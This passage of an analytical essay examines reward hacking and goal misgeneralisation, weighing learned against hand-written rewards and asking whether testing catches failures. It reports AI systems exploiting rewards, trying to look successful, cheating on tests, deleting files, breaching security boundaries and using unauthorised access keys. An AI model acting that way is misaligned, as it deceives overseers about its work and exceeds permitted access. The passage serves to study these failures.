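4. Designers should therefore learn rewards instead of writing them.

The collections prove that agents exploit written rewards in many fields, which is most of the opening claim. They can't establish that this happens often, as the claim also says. That requires experiments like those that counted how many published or newly written rewards were faulty. The collections also include a few suggestive cases on each side of the question about closing loopholes.

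The collections contain almost no evidence on whether learned rewards do better than hand-written ones. A list of failed hand-written rewards can't show that learned rewards fail less. The seven entries on learned rewards and human judges show only that these fail too.

One entry in the newer copy cites a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues that compared a hand-written reward with a learned one. A simulated two-legged walker that was rewarded for moving at a target speed learned to walk on one leg. Lee and colleagues also trained the walker on human preferences, and it used both legs. This supports learned rewards, although a designer could also have added a term for the idle leg. The entry describes only the failure and omits the result that would have helped the argument most.

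A case from nuclear fusion suggests that human judgement would not have been enough on its own. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that DeepMind trained to control plasma, the very hot gas in a fusion reactor. When it first held the plasma stable for two seconds, the physicists were "in awe". But the program had used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. They objected because they knew what the coils could bear, and would presumably have approved if they had compared only recordings of the plasma. The team removed those coils from the program's control and retrained it, and the new version kept the plasma stable without the strain.

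Krakovna's later work does not treat learned rewards as a solution. She, Dharna and their colleagues write that training on human feedback shifts the target of optimisation to the evaluator. They also doubt that retraining a model after each new exploit can reliably prevent unforeseen ones. This applies to learned rewards the same argument that the fifty loopholes are used to make against hand-written ones.

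### Would testing catch these failures?

Some sceptics accept the examples but doubt that they are signs of future disaster. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important decisions. A system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail at that stage.

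Most of the older cases fit this view. A minute of watching the boat was enough to reject its policy, so nobody would have used it to steer a ferry. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether testing works.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on hard tasks, AI systems already in use sometimes delete files, break through security boundaries or use access keys they were not supposed to use. The post includes only a little first-hand observation and relies partly on reports from others, chiefly Anthropic's own documents. It tentatively suggests that these systems try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. They don't lack common sense, and they passed whatever tests came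 before their release. But a system that tries to look successful will also try to do so in a test, much as Ofria's organisms did.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that developers noticed the behaviour and published it, so testing does find these faults, even if late. The protection testing gives probably depends on whether the test resembles the job and on how much damage a system can do before anyone checks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models were apparently trying to cheat on tests, suggests that testing can itself be dangerous. None of this favours learned rewards over written ones, because catching the failures of either depends on the quality of the test.

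### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues found an example by accident. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training an expert agent was present that visited them in the correct order. The agent learned that following the expert earned high reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

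The language model Gopher showed the same pattern. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values before answering. Gopher then did well on sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

In another experiment, researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level. The agents learned to run right while dodging enemies and obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

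No change to the reward would have helped while the coin stayed in the same place. Fetching the coin and running to the right-hand wall earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no evidence about which one the designers wanted. Human feedback would not have helped either, because judges would have preferred clips in which the agent got the coin, and it also reached the wall in those clips. A reward model fitted to their answers might have learned to reward reaching the wall, making the reward faulty as well as the agent's goal.

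Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible", the same grade they gave reward hacking, because it comes from a few studies in narrow settings. In CoinRun, researchers reduced the problem by changing the levels. The more often they moved the coin during training, the less often the agents ignored it afterwards.
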